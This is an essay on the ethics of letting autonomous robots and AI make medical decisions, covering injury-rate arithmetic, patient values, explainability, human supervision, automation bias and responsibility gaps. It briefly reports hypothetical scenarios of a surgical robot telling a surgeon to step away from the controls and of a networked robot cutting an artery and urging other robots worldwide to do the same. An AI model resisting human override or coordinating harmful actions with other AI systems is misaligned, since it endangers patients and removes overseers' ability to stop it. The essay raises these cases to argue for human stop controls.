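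This defence of the human surgeon is weaker than it looks because it depends on scarcity. The best surgeon can't operate on everyone, but a company can copy a robot's software. If the better option is available and costs no more, "good enough" is hard to defend, particularly when the difference is large. A hospital could reasonably keep its surgeons if the robot prevented one injury in 10,000 operations, but it would need a very good reason to keep them if five in a hundred of their patients died, compared with one in a hundred of the robot's.

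In *Ethics of medical AI*, Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela distinguish two reasons for delegating a task. Strategic delegation means handing it to someone who does it better, as most people do with plumbing. Economic delegation means handing it over to save time or money, as some people do with cleaning. Their example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that ranked cancer treatments for doctors. IBM gave both kinds of reason for using it, suggesting that Watson could detect patterns humans had missed and advertising that it usually agreed with doctors, so it could free them for other work. Di Nucci and colleagues argue that only a strategic reason could justify handing over the choice of a cancer treatment, and they found no such reason in Watson's case.

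Requiring a robot to outperform the human doctor seems right for a patient who already has a good oncologist. As a general rule it is too strict, because the time a hospital saves can go to other patients. If a robot that is only as safe as the surgeons allows 200 more operations a year, people on the waiting list benefit. This is a reason to permit delegation, but it doesn't make it wrong for a surgeon to treat her patient herself.

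### The patients a better robot would harm

In an invented example, surgeons would seriously injure 50 patients in 10,000 operations, and the robot would injure 30. We assume these are the true rates, so the only question is what follows from them. We also assume that only five patients would be injured whoever operated.

| | Robot would injure | Robot would not injure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
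| Surgeon would injure | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Surgeon would not injure | 25 | 9,925 | 9,950 |
| Total | 30 | 9,970 | 10,000 |

Suppose surgeons would injure 50 patients in a group and the robot would injure 30. If k patients would be injured either way, switching to the robot spares 50 − k people and harms 30 − k who would have been fine with a surgeon. When k is 5, for example, the switch spares 45 people and harms 25 others. The net gain is 20 whatever k is, but the number of people newly harmed can range from 0, when k is 30, to 30, when k is 0.

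A surgical trial can't measure k, the number of patients whom both the surgeon and the robot would injure, because each patient has the operation only once. Researchers can measure it for software that reads scans, by giving the same scans to the program and to doctors. If the two sets of injuries were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 10,000 × 0.005 × 0.003 = 0.15 patients, so choosing an overlap of five assumes that some patients are difficult for everyone. When injuries are this rare, a better robot will nearly always harm some people whom a surgeon would not have harmed. A committee that rejected every such robot for this reason would also have to reject most new drugs.

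Anderson and Anderson (2019), in *How Should AI Be Developed, Validated, and Implemented in Patient Care?*, come close to saying that the net gain of 20 would be enough to justify delegation. They discuss a program that detects cancer cells with 92 per cent success. They hold that, provided the program learned from a suitably diverse group of patients, the most important question is whether it detects more cancer than human pathologists do.

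The best argument for their view is that nobody can tell before the operation who the 25 will be. Each patient knows only that her risk is 0.5 per cent with a surgeon and 0.3 per cent with the robot, so every patient, including the 25, has the same reason to prefer the robot. Their injuries are terrible luck, but the hospital didn't trade their safety for someone else's.

The hospital operates on the patient whether it uses the robot or a surgeon, so it causes the injuries in both cases. One might object that it causes the 25 injuries by bringing in the robot but merely fails to prevent the other 45. That distinction has some force when the choice is between acting and leaving someone alone, which is not the choice here.

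The argument does fail if someone can predict who will be harmed. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 patients have scarring from earlier surgery, and that the injuries fall like this:

| Patients | Injured by surgeons | Injured by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with scarring | 10 | 20 |
| 9,000 without | 40 | 10 |
| All 10,000 | 50 | 30 |

A patient with scarring now knows that the robot would double her risk of injury, from 1 to 2 per cent, and she has no reason to accept that for the sake of the average. The hospital can use patients' notes to identify the 1,000 with scarring and send them to surgeons and the rest to the robot. This would reduce the total to 20 injuries a year, fewer than if either surgeons or the robot treated everyone. Premise 2 therefore holds only for the 9,000 patients without scarring, and delegating all 10,000 cases would injure ten more people a year than dividing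 them this way.

People also worry about the kind of mistake a robot might make, such as cutting something that no surgeon would ever cut. Such a mistake is no worse for the patient than an understandable one that does the same damage, but it should make a committee less confident in the figure of 30, because an unforeseen failure suggests that the tests missed others. It can also leave a family with nobody it seems fair to hold responsible, which isn't reflected in the average.

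If the harm is unpredictable and the rates are reliable, the net gain is a good reason to allow the robot to operate. A gain of 20 in 10,000 means one fewer injury in every 500 operations, so whether it also makes using a surgeon wrong depends on what else a patient might reasonably care about.

### Accuracy does not choose the goal

Premise 1 assumes that everyone agrees which outcome is best. In many clinical decisions they don't. Take two invented cancer treatments. The first cures 60 patients in 100 but leaves them with permanently numb hands, and the second cures 52 with no lasting harm. Let w be the value a patient puts on life with numb hands, as a fraction of the value of life without them. If being cured is all that differs otherwise, the first treatment is better for her only if

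0.60 × w > 0.52, which means w > 0.87

A pianist might put w at 0.7 and choose the second treatment. Someone who most wants to see her grandchildren grow up might put it at 0.95 and choose the first. Even a perfect program that calculated the 60 and the 52 exactly couldn't determine w from the scans.

Watson for Oncology ranked treatments by disease-free survival, the chance of staying alive and free of the cancer. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall objected that this puts one goal ahead of what the patient wants, and so threatens shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient choose a treatment together based on the patient's values. Some dying patients, for example, prefer comfort to more treatment. Di Nucci and colleagues add that a company tends to pick a goal it can easily measure, and that once the program is in use, a contested choice of goal becomes the default without anyone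 having argued for it.

Di Nucci thought McDougall's worry about autonomy overlooked the difference between giving evidence-based advice and making a decision. In DataEthics' *Bioethics professor: it is about finding the middle ground*, he says that these are separate tasks and that patients need to take part only in the decision. Watson gave advice, so the patient could still choose. In *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, McDougall (2019) replied that she saw opportunities in such systems as well as risks.

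Di Nucci's defence works for Watson, which only gives advice, but not for a fully autonomous robot, which also acts. Bjerring and Busch's position has the same limit. They think doctors can use black-box software and still treat patients as people with their own values, because the doctor can discuss those values with the patient and look for another treatment if the program's choice conflicts with them. They grant that there would be deep problems if the software replaced the doctor. The usual answer to the objection about values therefore depends on having a doctor involved, and full autonomy removes the doctor.

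A developer could build a program that asks each patient what she cares about and ranks the options accordingly. This would be an improvement, and might even do better than a hurried doctor who never asks. But someone would have to test how well the program finds out what patients value, because that is a different skill from predicting survival, and a robot's excellent record on cancer outcomes would be no evidence of it.

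Some patients don't want to choose. Bjerring and Busch acknowledge that people with cancer vary in how much they want to take part in decisions, and a patient may tell her surgeon to do whatever he thinks best. She could say the same to a robot. Her permission would then give the robot authority over her goals, and its performance would be her reason for giving permission.

### Can a track record replace an explanation?

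A patient may also want to know why she is getting a treatment. A doctor could retrace the steps of an older "expert system" because it applied rules that engineers had learned from doctors. Many medical AI systems are instead deep learning networks, which pass an input such as a scan through layers of simple calculations. These calculations depend on weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. A network can have millions of them, so retracing its steps doesn't yield anything a person would recognise as a reason.

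Bjerring and Busch call a system a black box if people can control its inputs and see its outputs but can't explain why the inputs produce those outputs. They argue that relying on such systems conflicts with the idea that doctor and patient should share information and deliberate together, because the doctor has no medical reasoning to share. The philosopher Berman Chan also argues that doctors who use black-box algorithms would compromise proper patient care.

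The ethicist Alex John London has replied that many medical treatments work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin and lithium without knowing how either worked. Durán and Jongsma also hold that evidence of a system's reliability can be enough to justify using it, and Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, argues that rigorous validation can meet much of the need for explanation.

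The aspirin comparison is a good response to the claim that a treatment must have a known mechanism, but a weaker one to a patient who asks why a treatment was recommended for her. A doctor who can't explain how aspirin works can still say that the patient has a headache and that aspirin relieves headaches. With a black-box program, the doctor may not know which features led to the recommendation, and so can't easily tell whether the patient resembles the people on whom the program performed well.

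In a guest post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, Hodson imagines a surgical robot making an unorthodox move and the human surgeon reaching for the controls. The robot sends a message telling the surgeon to step away, because data from every robotic operation that year show that its approach is best. Hodson thinks the surgeon would find it hard to justify taking over. A reader commented that the message gives no reason for the move.

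A surgical robot's good record is a reason to expect its next move to work, but no one can check that reason against what is on the screen. If the robot has mistaken the bile duct for the artery, its record over the past year will look the same as if it hadn't. If the robot also explains that "this is the artery, because it pulses and runs to the gallbladder wall", a surgeon can look at the screen and reject the claim if it is wrong.

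How much it matters that a machine can't explain its decisions depends on how good its performance record is. Di Nucci and colleagues point out that a diagnostic program can often be tested on cases whose right answer is already known, but the best cancer treatment for a particular person usually isn't known. Without an independent standard, doctors need to see the program's reasons. Bile duct injuries from surgery are much easier to count, so a robot with thousands of recorded operations and few injuries could reasonably operate without explaining its decisions. A program that picks chemotherapy would still need to explain its choices if the main evidence for it is that it agrees with experts.

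Some programs are opaque because companies keep them secret for commercial reasons, not because the mathematics is hard to interpret. A hospital can refuse to buy on those terms.

Even a complete explanation would not be enough to justify a treatment. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, argue that doctors can justify a decision to a patient only if it fits her values and preferences. A program could show every step of its reasoning and still recommend six months of chemotherapy to someone who wants to spend those months at home. If this argument is right, making the machine transparent may matter less than making its recommendations fit the patient's values.

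### Are robots held to a stricter standard than surgeons?

Surgeons also make mistakes that nobody predicted, and they sometimes construct their explanations afterwards, so demanding more of a machine seems unfair and possibly harmful. Patuzzo, Balistreri and colleagues (2023) make this case for surgical robots in *Is a robot surgeon with AI the ideal surgeon?* To the worry that a robot might act unpredictably or mishandle an emergency, they reply that humans might also act unpredictably and that surgeons don't always have a solution in an emergency either. They conclude that the robot is arguably superior and therefore the more desirable choice.

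Patuzzo and colleagues are right that both humans and robots can fail unexpectedly, but this doesn't show that robots fail less often. They infer that from the robots' greater logical and analytical power, without counting failures, and the robots they discuss don't yet exist. They treat the wish to have a surgeon standing by, even in a future where robots have been found to fail less often, as a psychological need. It might also be a sensible precaution against failures too rare to have been counted.

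Holding robots to a stricter safety standard than surgeons can harm patients. Using the invented rates above, suppose there are 10,000 operations a year and a regulator refuses to allow the robot until its injuries fall from 30 a year to 10. If engineers need three years to get there, surgeons will injure 60 more people in that time than the robot would have. The regulator never sees these people as a group, and none of them can know that the robot would have spared them.

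It is reasonable to hold a robot to a stricter standard of evidence than a newly qualified surgeon, because its true injury rate is harder to establish. People have centuries of experience with how surgeons fail, and a surgeon facing a case beyond her ability usually knows it and can say so. A software fault can simultaneously injure patients in every hospital that uses the robot. Once a committee trusts the estimated injury rate, including the risk of a shared fault, it has much less reason to insist that the robot be several times safer than the people it would replace.

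Hospitals have also sometimes bought surgical robots without requiring proof that they improve on existing surgery. *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery* (Haltaufderheide, Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 66 publications on robots that surgeons control. Ethicists broadly agree that benefit to patients is an important reason for using these robots, and some think it should come first. Yet the review cites commentators who found little robust evidence that robot-assisted surgery is better than keyhole or open surgery. By then, surgeons had already used the da Vinci robot in about 8.5 million procedures. A committee that requires proof of superiority from an autonomous robot is therefore setting a higher standard than hospitals set for these earlier robots, but the earlier standard was probably too low.

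### What is lost when no person provides the care

Another objection is that results aren't all that matters, even if the robot's are better. Being looked after by someone who has taken responsibility for you may be valuable in itself. The Council of Europe's *Emergent challenges in the doctor-patient relationship* warns against reducing the doctor to a service provider who can't exercise the full range of medical virtues.

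Hodson replies that a patient under anaesthetic is unlikely to feel any loss of connection. Some patients may even prefer a robot, since surveys show that they find the presence of trainees an invasion of privacy. Patuzzo and colleagues add that patients often want kindness and attention, which a machine can imitate without losing its temper. They also argue that a good surgeon tries to set emotion aside in the operating room anyway.

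These replies deal with how the care feels. They don't quite answer the objection, because a person can value something she doesn't experience at the time. Many people would mind discovering that a program had written a friend's letters, even if the letters had comforted them. Similarly, a patient might care whether anybody was concerned for her while she was unconscious.

The value a patient places on human care can be weighed against the added risk. In the example, choosing the surgeon adds one serious injury in 500 operations. A patient who accepted that risk to have a person operate would not be obviously irrational, since people take comparable risks for smaller benefits. Far fewer patients would accept the risk if the surgeon added one injury in 20. The value of human care therefore counts against the claim that using a surgeon is always wrong. It is a weak reason to bar a hospital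 from offering the robot, because patients who don't share the preference would then face the added risk too.

Much of the relationship between doctor and patient also takes place outside the operation. A hospital can let the robot do the cutting and have a doctor talk to the patient before and after. These conversations could perhaps be longer, since Di Nucci and colleagues note that delegation could free doctors' time. Patuzzo and colleagues caution that this will happen only if the new systems do not weaken doctors' authority over care.

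### Three decisions in one gallbladder operation

For most treatments, "Should the robot decide?" is too broad a question. A hypothetical 58-year-old woman has had two painful gallstone attacks in the past year. Her care involves at least three decisions, and a robot's better performance matters differently for each.

The first decision is whether to operate at all. The patient could have her gallbladder out now or wait to see whether the attacks return. A program might predict better than any doctor that she has a 40 per cent chance of another bad attack within two years. That would help her, but she would still have to decide whether that risk is worse than the certainty of an operation with a small chance of lasting injury. Someone who lives alone and dreads hospitals could reasonably wait, while someone about to spend a year abroad could reasonably have the operation now. Because the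 choice depends on what matters to the patient, a robot's skill at operating or predicting doesn't justify letting it decide.

The second is which risks to accept if the operation turns out to be difficult. Inflammation can make it hard to tell the bile duct from nearby structures. The surgeon can carry on, or stop short and leave part of the gallbladder behind, which is safer for the duct but may mean another procedure later. Suppose carrying on injures the duct in 1 per cent of such patients, while stopping short injures it in 0.2 per cent but leads to a second procedure in 8 per cent. In 1,000 patients, stopping short prevents eight duct injuries and causes 80 extra procedures. Stopping short is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks a duct injury is more than ten times as bad as a second procedure.

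The patient will be asleep when the question comes up, so someone has to settle it beforehand. If she and her doctor agree on a rule, a robot could follow it, perhaps more faithfully than a surgeon who is reluctant to leave an operation unfinished.

The third decision is how to cut: where to grip, which layer of tissue to separate, and how close to place the clips. Patients share the same goal in these choices, which is to avoid injury, and the hospital can count injuries. Premise 1 is most plausible here, and there would be a strong case for letting a robot make these choices if it had been proven on living patients. SRT-H has attempted roughly this part of the operation, but only on organs from dead pigs.

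Even here a value judgement can hide inside a technical setting. Before cutting, the robot has to be sufficiently sure that it has found the right structure. Let p be the chance that it is wrong, L the harm from cutting the wrong structure, and C the harm from stopping. Cutting is the better choice only when

p × L < C, or p < C/L

If a duct injury is 50 times as bad as stopping, the robot should cut only when its chance of being wrong is below 2 per cent. If the injury is 200 times as bad, the limit is 0.5 per cent. The software needs some limit. If nobody at the hospital asks about it, an engineer will have decided how bad a duct injury is, much as IBM chose disease-free survival for Watson.

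| Decision | What a better robot contributes | What its performance leaves open | Does better performance justify delegating it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to operate | More accurate odds | How the patient weighs pain against surgery | No |
| Which risks to accept | More accurate odds, and faithful use of an agreed rule | The rule itself | Only the use of the rule |
| How to cut | Fewer injuries | How sure the robot must be before cutting | Yes, once someone accountable has set that limit |

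A surgical robot could be fully autonomous in how it cuts while the patient and her doctor decide everything about the purpose of the surgery.

### When the alternative is no surgeon

Many people have no access to a competent surgeon, although the argument so far has assumed that one is available. *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) describes a shortage of surgeons in microsurgery, which repairs vessels and nerves too small for ordinary techniques. Only a few highly trained surgeons can do it, while ageing populations and the complications of diabetes are increasing the number of patients who need it. Robots that could join small vessels by themselves might treat some of the people who now go without.

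A shortage of surgeons changes premise 2, because for patients who would otherwise go untreated, the robot should be compared with no treatment. Suppose that 10,000 people in a region need an operation and that surgeons can treat 6,000 of them, injuring 0.5 per cent. The available robot injures 0.8 per cent of its patients. Without treatment, 10 per cent of the other 4,000 people would come to serious harm from their illness. If the robot operates on those 4,000, it will injure 32 of them but prevent serious harm to 400, provided its operations work against the illness. The hospital should keep its surgeons for the 6,000 and has an excellent reason to use the robot for the rest, even though it is less safe than a surgeon.

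Delegating a decision to a robot can be justified even if the robot doesn't outperform surgeons, as long as it does better than the care the patient would otherwise get, which is sometimes none. The objections about explanation and human care are also weaker when a patient has no access to a surgeon, since that patient isn't giving up either.

Robots might not reach the places where surgeons are scarce. Ficuciello and colleagues warn that fully autonomous surgical robots might cost so much that they would benefit only the affluent and people in unusual situations, such as astronauts or soldiers wounded in enemy territory. Software is cheaper to distribute, but Di Nucci and colleagues see problems with it too. Licence fees could worsen the finances of a poor health system. A country without cancer specialists would struggle to judge whether a program's advice was good, and a program that learned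 from doctors in New York may not suit patients with a different diet and environment.

They also suggest that a country such as India might do better in the long run to spend the money on medical education. If no surgeon is available for this year's patients, that may justify using the robot for them. But a health ministry that stops training surgeons because it has bought robots will help cause a shortage for next decade's patients too, and it can't then cite that shortage as though it had no part in it.

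## Deciding whether a human should stay in charge

A hospital that lets a robot make decisions can still give someone the power to approve, stop or overrule them. The two main reasons to do so are that a supervisor might catch the robot's mistakes, and that there will be a person to answer for it if the robot harms a patient. A supervisor who is bad at spotting the robot's errors can still be held responsible for them, so the second reason can apply even when the first doesn't.

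### When supervision reduces errors

Suppose the robot makes the wrong decision in a share r of cases. A supervisor reviews every decision, corrects a share c of the wrong ones and mistakenly overrules a share w of the right ones. After her review, the remaining errors are the ones she missed, r(1 − c), plus the ones she introduced, (1 − r)w. The final error rate is

r(1 − c) + (1 − r)w

Without her the rate would be r, so supervision reduces errors only if

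rc > (1 − r)w

Suppose a robot is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and its human supervisor corrects half of its mistakes but wrongly overrules 2 per cent of its correct decisions. In 10,000 cases, the robot makes 200 errors and the supervisor corrects 100 of them, leaving 100. She also overrules 196 of its 9,800 correct decisions. The total is 296 errors, or 2.96 per cent of cases, almost 50 per cent more than the robot would have made alone.

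Helping gets harder for the human as the robot improves, because there are fewer mistakes to fix and more correct decisions to spoil. Rearranging the condition gives c/w > (1 − r)/r.

| Robot's error rate | How many times larger than w must c be? | Highest w at which correcting half the errors still helps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 2% | 49 | 1.0% |
| 0.5% | 199 | 0.25% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.05% |

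If the robot errs once in a thousand cases, a supervisor who catches half of its errors will add more errors than they remove if they overrule more than about one correct decision in 2,000. Few people are likely to be that restrained, particularly if they think their job is to find mistakes.

The formula counts every error equally, though some matter much more than others. A supervisor who stops a surgical robot unnecessarily keeps the patient under anaesthetic for a few extra minutes, while failing to stop it when she should may leave the patient with a damaged bile duct. In the example, the supervisor prevents 100 errors and causes 196, so she still does more good than harm if the errors she prevents are, on average, more than about twice as bad as the ones she causes. This is a good reason to give supervisors a stop button that does little damage when pressed by mistake, but a weaker reason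 to let them replace the robot's plan with their own.

A supervisor can also limit the harm when a fault suddenly makes the robot worse. In the earlier example of a faulty update, the robot's injury rate rose from 0.1 to 5 per cent for one week, in a country with 100,000 gallbladder operations a year. Suppose supervisors prevent half of the robot's injuries but cause an injury in one of every thousand operations that would otherwise have gone well. They would add about 49 injuries over the ordinary weeks and prevent about 46 in the faulty one, so the year's total would barely change. The country could do better by tracking injuries at all its hospitals and switching the robot off after the first few, which requires people to watch the results but not every operation.

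### Do people improve on an AI that is better than they are?

In most experiments that combine people with AI, the AI proposes an answer and a person makes the final choice, which is close to full review. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compared performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, corrected for small samples.

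On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). When the people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, as it would be in a hospital considering a robot that outperforms its doctors, adding a person produced worse results than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Two tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues describe show the difference. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. When the task was to identify birds, the AI alone was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and people with the AI 90 per cent. To reach 90 per cent on birds, people must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's mistakes. With the hotel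 reviews, they must have overruled more than 5 per cent of its correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This is plausible, but the pooled results don't test it.

The best-known medical trial supports the same conclusion. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. A randomly chosen group could use the language model GPT-4 as well as the usual reference sources. Experts who didn't know which group each doctor was in gave the GPT-4 users a median score of 76 per cent and the others 74 per cent. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 points, so the model might have helped modestly or not at all. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent on the same cases.

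In the trial, doctors who had access to GPT-4 scored 16 points lower than GPT-4 did alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial did not measure why. The doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The trial is only indirect evidence about supervision, because the doctors had to decide what to ask the model, whereas someone supervising an autonomous program would see its answer every time.

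A later trial, described in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, was more encouraging. Researchers randomised 92 doctors to work through five cases about how to treat a patient, with or without GPT-4. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, doctors with the model scored 6.5 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case. This gain over doctors working without the model is a reason to give doctors the tool, but not to put a doctor in charge of a tool that already does better alone.

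The models in these studies are now old, but experiments with newer ones have so far shown the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in their earlier analysis. On average, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the results allowed that second comparison. AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and the team checked only small samples by hand, so some of the inputs may be wrong.

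Dividing a task between people and AI may work better than having one check the other's complete answer. Combinations that divided the work tended to do well in both analyses. The 2024 analysis had only three such experiments, though, and their average gain was not statistically clear. The 2026 analysis found a clearer association, but studies that divide up the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

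Results like these have led some doctors to predict that AI alone would probably provide better care than doctors or doctor-AI teams in the "cognitive" parts of medicine. The prediction appeared in an August 2026 article in the medical journal JAMA, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. Two of the article's authors, Neal Khosla, who runs an AI health company, and the investor Vinod Khosla, would profit if hospitals agreed. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that a hospital shouldn't assume a supervisor helps. It can test its own staff by mixing cases with known answers into the ones they review, then counting how many errors they fix and how many correct decisions they overturn.

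### Why supervisors miss mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 to 45 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Experience reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

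These figures give rough estimates of c and w. The radiologists rejected or spoiled about 20 per cent of the correct suggestions, so w was about 0.2, and c was between 0.2 and 0.45. Supervision reduces errors only if r is greater than w/(c + w), so even the best group would have improved only on an AI that was wrong more than about 31 per cent of the time. One experiment with planted mistakes can't establish how radiologists behave at work, but that threshold is far above the error rate at which any hospital would let an AI act alone.

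People may also supervise a better machine less carefully. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI evaluated job applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. A surgeon who has watched a robot complete 500 operations without a mistake has little reason to expect one in the next, so c may fall along with r.

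Telling supervisors to be more sceptical may not solve the problem, because it could make them overrule more of the robot's good decisions along with the bad ones. Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that people also discount correct AI advice.

### What happens to skills that doctors stop using

A supervisor also has to stay skilled enough to notice an error and take over. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI.

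A fall of six percentage points within months is worrying, but the researchers did not assign the AI at random. They compared different patients at different times, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload might explain part of the fall. The AI in this study only pointed out suspicious areas, and the doctors still did every procedure. Someone who only watches a robot operate would get much less practice.

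The American Medical Association (2026) reported in *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* that 81 per cent of the US doctors it surveyed used AI at work and that 88 per cent were concerned about losing skills. They were most concerned about doctors in their first ten years of practice, who may never acquire the skills.

Sending only the difficult cases to surgeons could make the problem worse. Suppose a surgeon used to do 200 gallbladder operations a year, and a robot now does all but the hardest 5 per cent. She is left with ten, none of them the routine kind she learned on. The hospital could reserve some ordinary operations for its surgeons. In the earlier example, where surgeons injured 50 patients in 10,000 and the robot 30, reserving 1,000 operations a year would cause about two extra injuries. It may be reasonable to accept those injuries in order to have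 someone competent to take over when the robot fails.

### Reviewing everything, some cases or nothing

A supervisor doesn't have to check every decision. In an arrangement called escalation, the robot handles the cases it is sure about and passes the rest to a human. Suppose again that the robot would make 200 errors in 10,000 cases on its own, but it passes on the 500 cases it is least sure about, which include 120 of those errors. A doctor decides these 500 cases and gets 10 per cent of them wrong.

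| Arrangement | Cases a human handles | Errors in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 200 |
| Full review, correcting 50% of errors and spoiling 2% of correct decisions | 10,000 | 296 |
| Full review, correcting 80% of errors and spoiling 0.2% of correct decisions | 10,000 | 60 |
| Escalation of the 500 most doubtful cases | 500 | 130 |

Escalation works here because the doctor is wrong in 10 per cent of the difficult cases, whereas the robot would have been wrong in 24 per cent. It takes only a twentieth of the human work of full review. If the robot could not identify the difficult cases, the 500 it passed on would contain only about ten of its errors, and the doctor's mistakes could easily outnumber them. The robot's estimate of its own uncertainty is therefore as important as its accuracy, and a hospital has to test that estimate separately.

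Full review is still the best of the four options if the reviewer is very good. Escalation leaves the 80 errors that the robot made with confidence, because no human sees those cases.

Jones and Bramstedt (2026), in *The Bot is Up!*, use a fictional operation to show why such errors matter. A robot completes its planned surgery but misses a treatable cancer next to the target, and the patient finds out six months later. They recommend that robots alert the surgeon when they are uncertain, but this robot detected nothing to be uncertain about. Partly for this reason, they think a surgeon should watch every operation for now and be able to stop the robot at any time.

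Their other story supports the same policy. A networked robot decides to cut a major artery during a hernia repair and encourages others around the world to do the same, endangering more than 50,000 patients. The scenario is extreme, but a surgeon in each room would be a defence that doesn't depend on the robots' software. How well that defence works depends on how fast the surgeon can react. A doctor can hold back a suspicious prescription for an hour, but a surgeon who sees a blade in the wrong place may have only a second or two to stop it.

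Removing the human reviewer is more promising for software that reads scans. Muyskens, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *When can we Kick (Some) Humans “Out of the Loop”?*, discuss Spine AI, a program developed in Singapore that measures narrowing of the spinal canal on MRI scans. They divide the patient's care into seven steps, from the first visit to the recommended treatment, and argue that a future version could scan, measure and diagnose without a radiologist. A clinician would still see the patient before and after those steps. They would allow the program to work without a radiologist when it is at least as accurate as experts, a mistake would do little harm, and it would greatly improve speed, accuracy and cost.

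Removing the radiologist may save less time than giving her an AI tool. Spine AI cut a radiologist's reporting time from about ten minutes to three while she still checked the results. With 67,000 scans a year in Singapore, that saves about 7,800 hours. Removing her would save at most the other three minutes per scan, or about 3,350 hours a year. A country with plenty of radiologists can therefore get most of the benefit and keep human review. Muyskens and colleagues point out that where radiologists are scarce, the real alternative may be that nobody reads the scan.

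Their requirement that mistakes do little harm is a sensible precaution, but high stakes don't automatically favour a human. If reviewers spoil more decisions than they correct, their interference also does more harm as the stakes rise. High stakes justify demanding better evidence about both the robot and the reviewer. A hospital without that evidence can start with full review and reduce it as results come in, as Utah is doing in phases with its prescription programme.

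### Is there a gap when no human decided?

People are normally responsible for what they can foresee and control. The engineers who build a learning machine can't foresee everything it will do, and its users can't fully control it, so it might cause harm that nobody can fairly be held responsible for. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. If a weapon chooses its own targets and kills the wrong people, he argued, it may be unfair to blame the programmers or the commanding officer, and it makes no sense to punish the machine. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because someone must be held responsible for killing in war.

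This conclusion doesn't carry over easily to medicine. A robot surgeon is supposed to help the person it operates on, and that person can agree to the risk. Banning a robot that was safer than surgeons would mean accepting more injuries in order to have someone to blame for them. Matthias's argument also applies best to machines that keep learning after their release, while many medical programs change only when the manufacturer updates them.

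Daniel Tigard denies that autonomous machines create a responsibility gap. In a 2021 paper, he argues that our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with them. Patients can demand explanations, compensation and changes from the people who build and run a robot, even if none of those people controlled the movement that caused the harm.

John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and thinks they can sometimes be good. In some tragic choices, every option wrongs somebody, and the person who chooses carries the guilt. When two patients need the last intensive care bed, for example, it might be kinder to let a machine choose than to make a doctor live with the decision. But a hospital with too few beds would also benefit if nobody seemed responsible for the shortage.

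O'Sullivan, Nevejans and colleagues distinguish three kinds of responsibility in *Legal, regulatory, and ethical frameworks for development of standards in artificial intelligence*. Roughly, accountability is a duty to explain what happened, liability is a duty to pay for it, and culpability is deserving punishment for it. A hospital and a manufacturer can agree in advance who will explain and who will pay, but not who will be culpable, because that depends on whether anyone did something wrong.

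When a robot injures a patient, often someone will have done something wrong. A manager may have ignored a warning, or an engineer may have set a careless limit on how sure the robot had to be before cutting. If everyone acted well and the robot still hurt a patient, nobody deserves punishment. Medicine already has cases like this, such as an allergic reaction that no one could have predicted. Adding a supervisor who couldn't have prevented the injury would only give people someone to accuse who wasn't at fault.

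### The supervisor who takes the blame

A human operator with little real control can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology's reputation. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Jamjoom and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma*, asked 2,191 people in 78 countries whether the surgeon, the manufacturer, the hospital or another party was most responsible for the harm in five hypothetical operations.

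| What went wrong | What the robot did | Blamed most often |
|---|---|---|
| A major blood vessel was cut during remote heart surgery | Followed the surgeon's movements | Surgeon, 67.6% |
| A vessel was cut because a robotic telescope gave wrong information | Informed the surgeon | Manufacturer, 69.6% |
| A screw ended up in the wrong part of the spine | Carried out the surgeon's correct plan badly | Manufacturer, 63.4% |
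| A technically successful hip replacement left the patient in worse pain | Planned and performed the operation | Surgeon, 45.6% |
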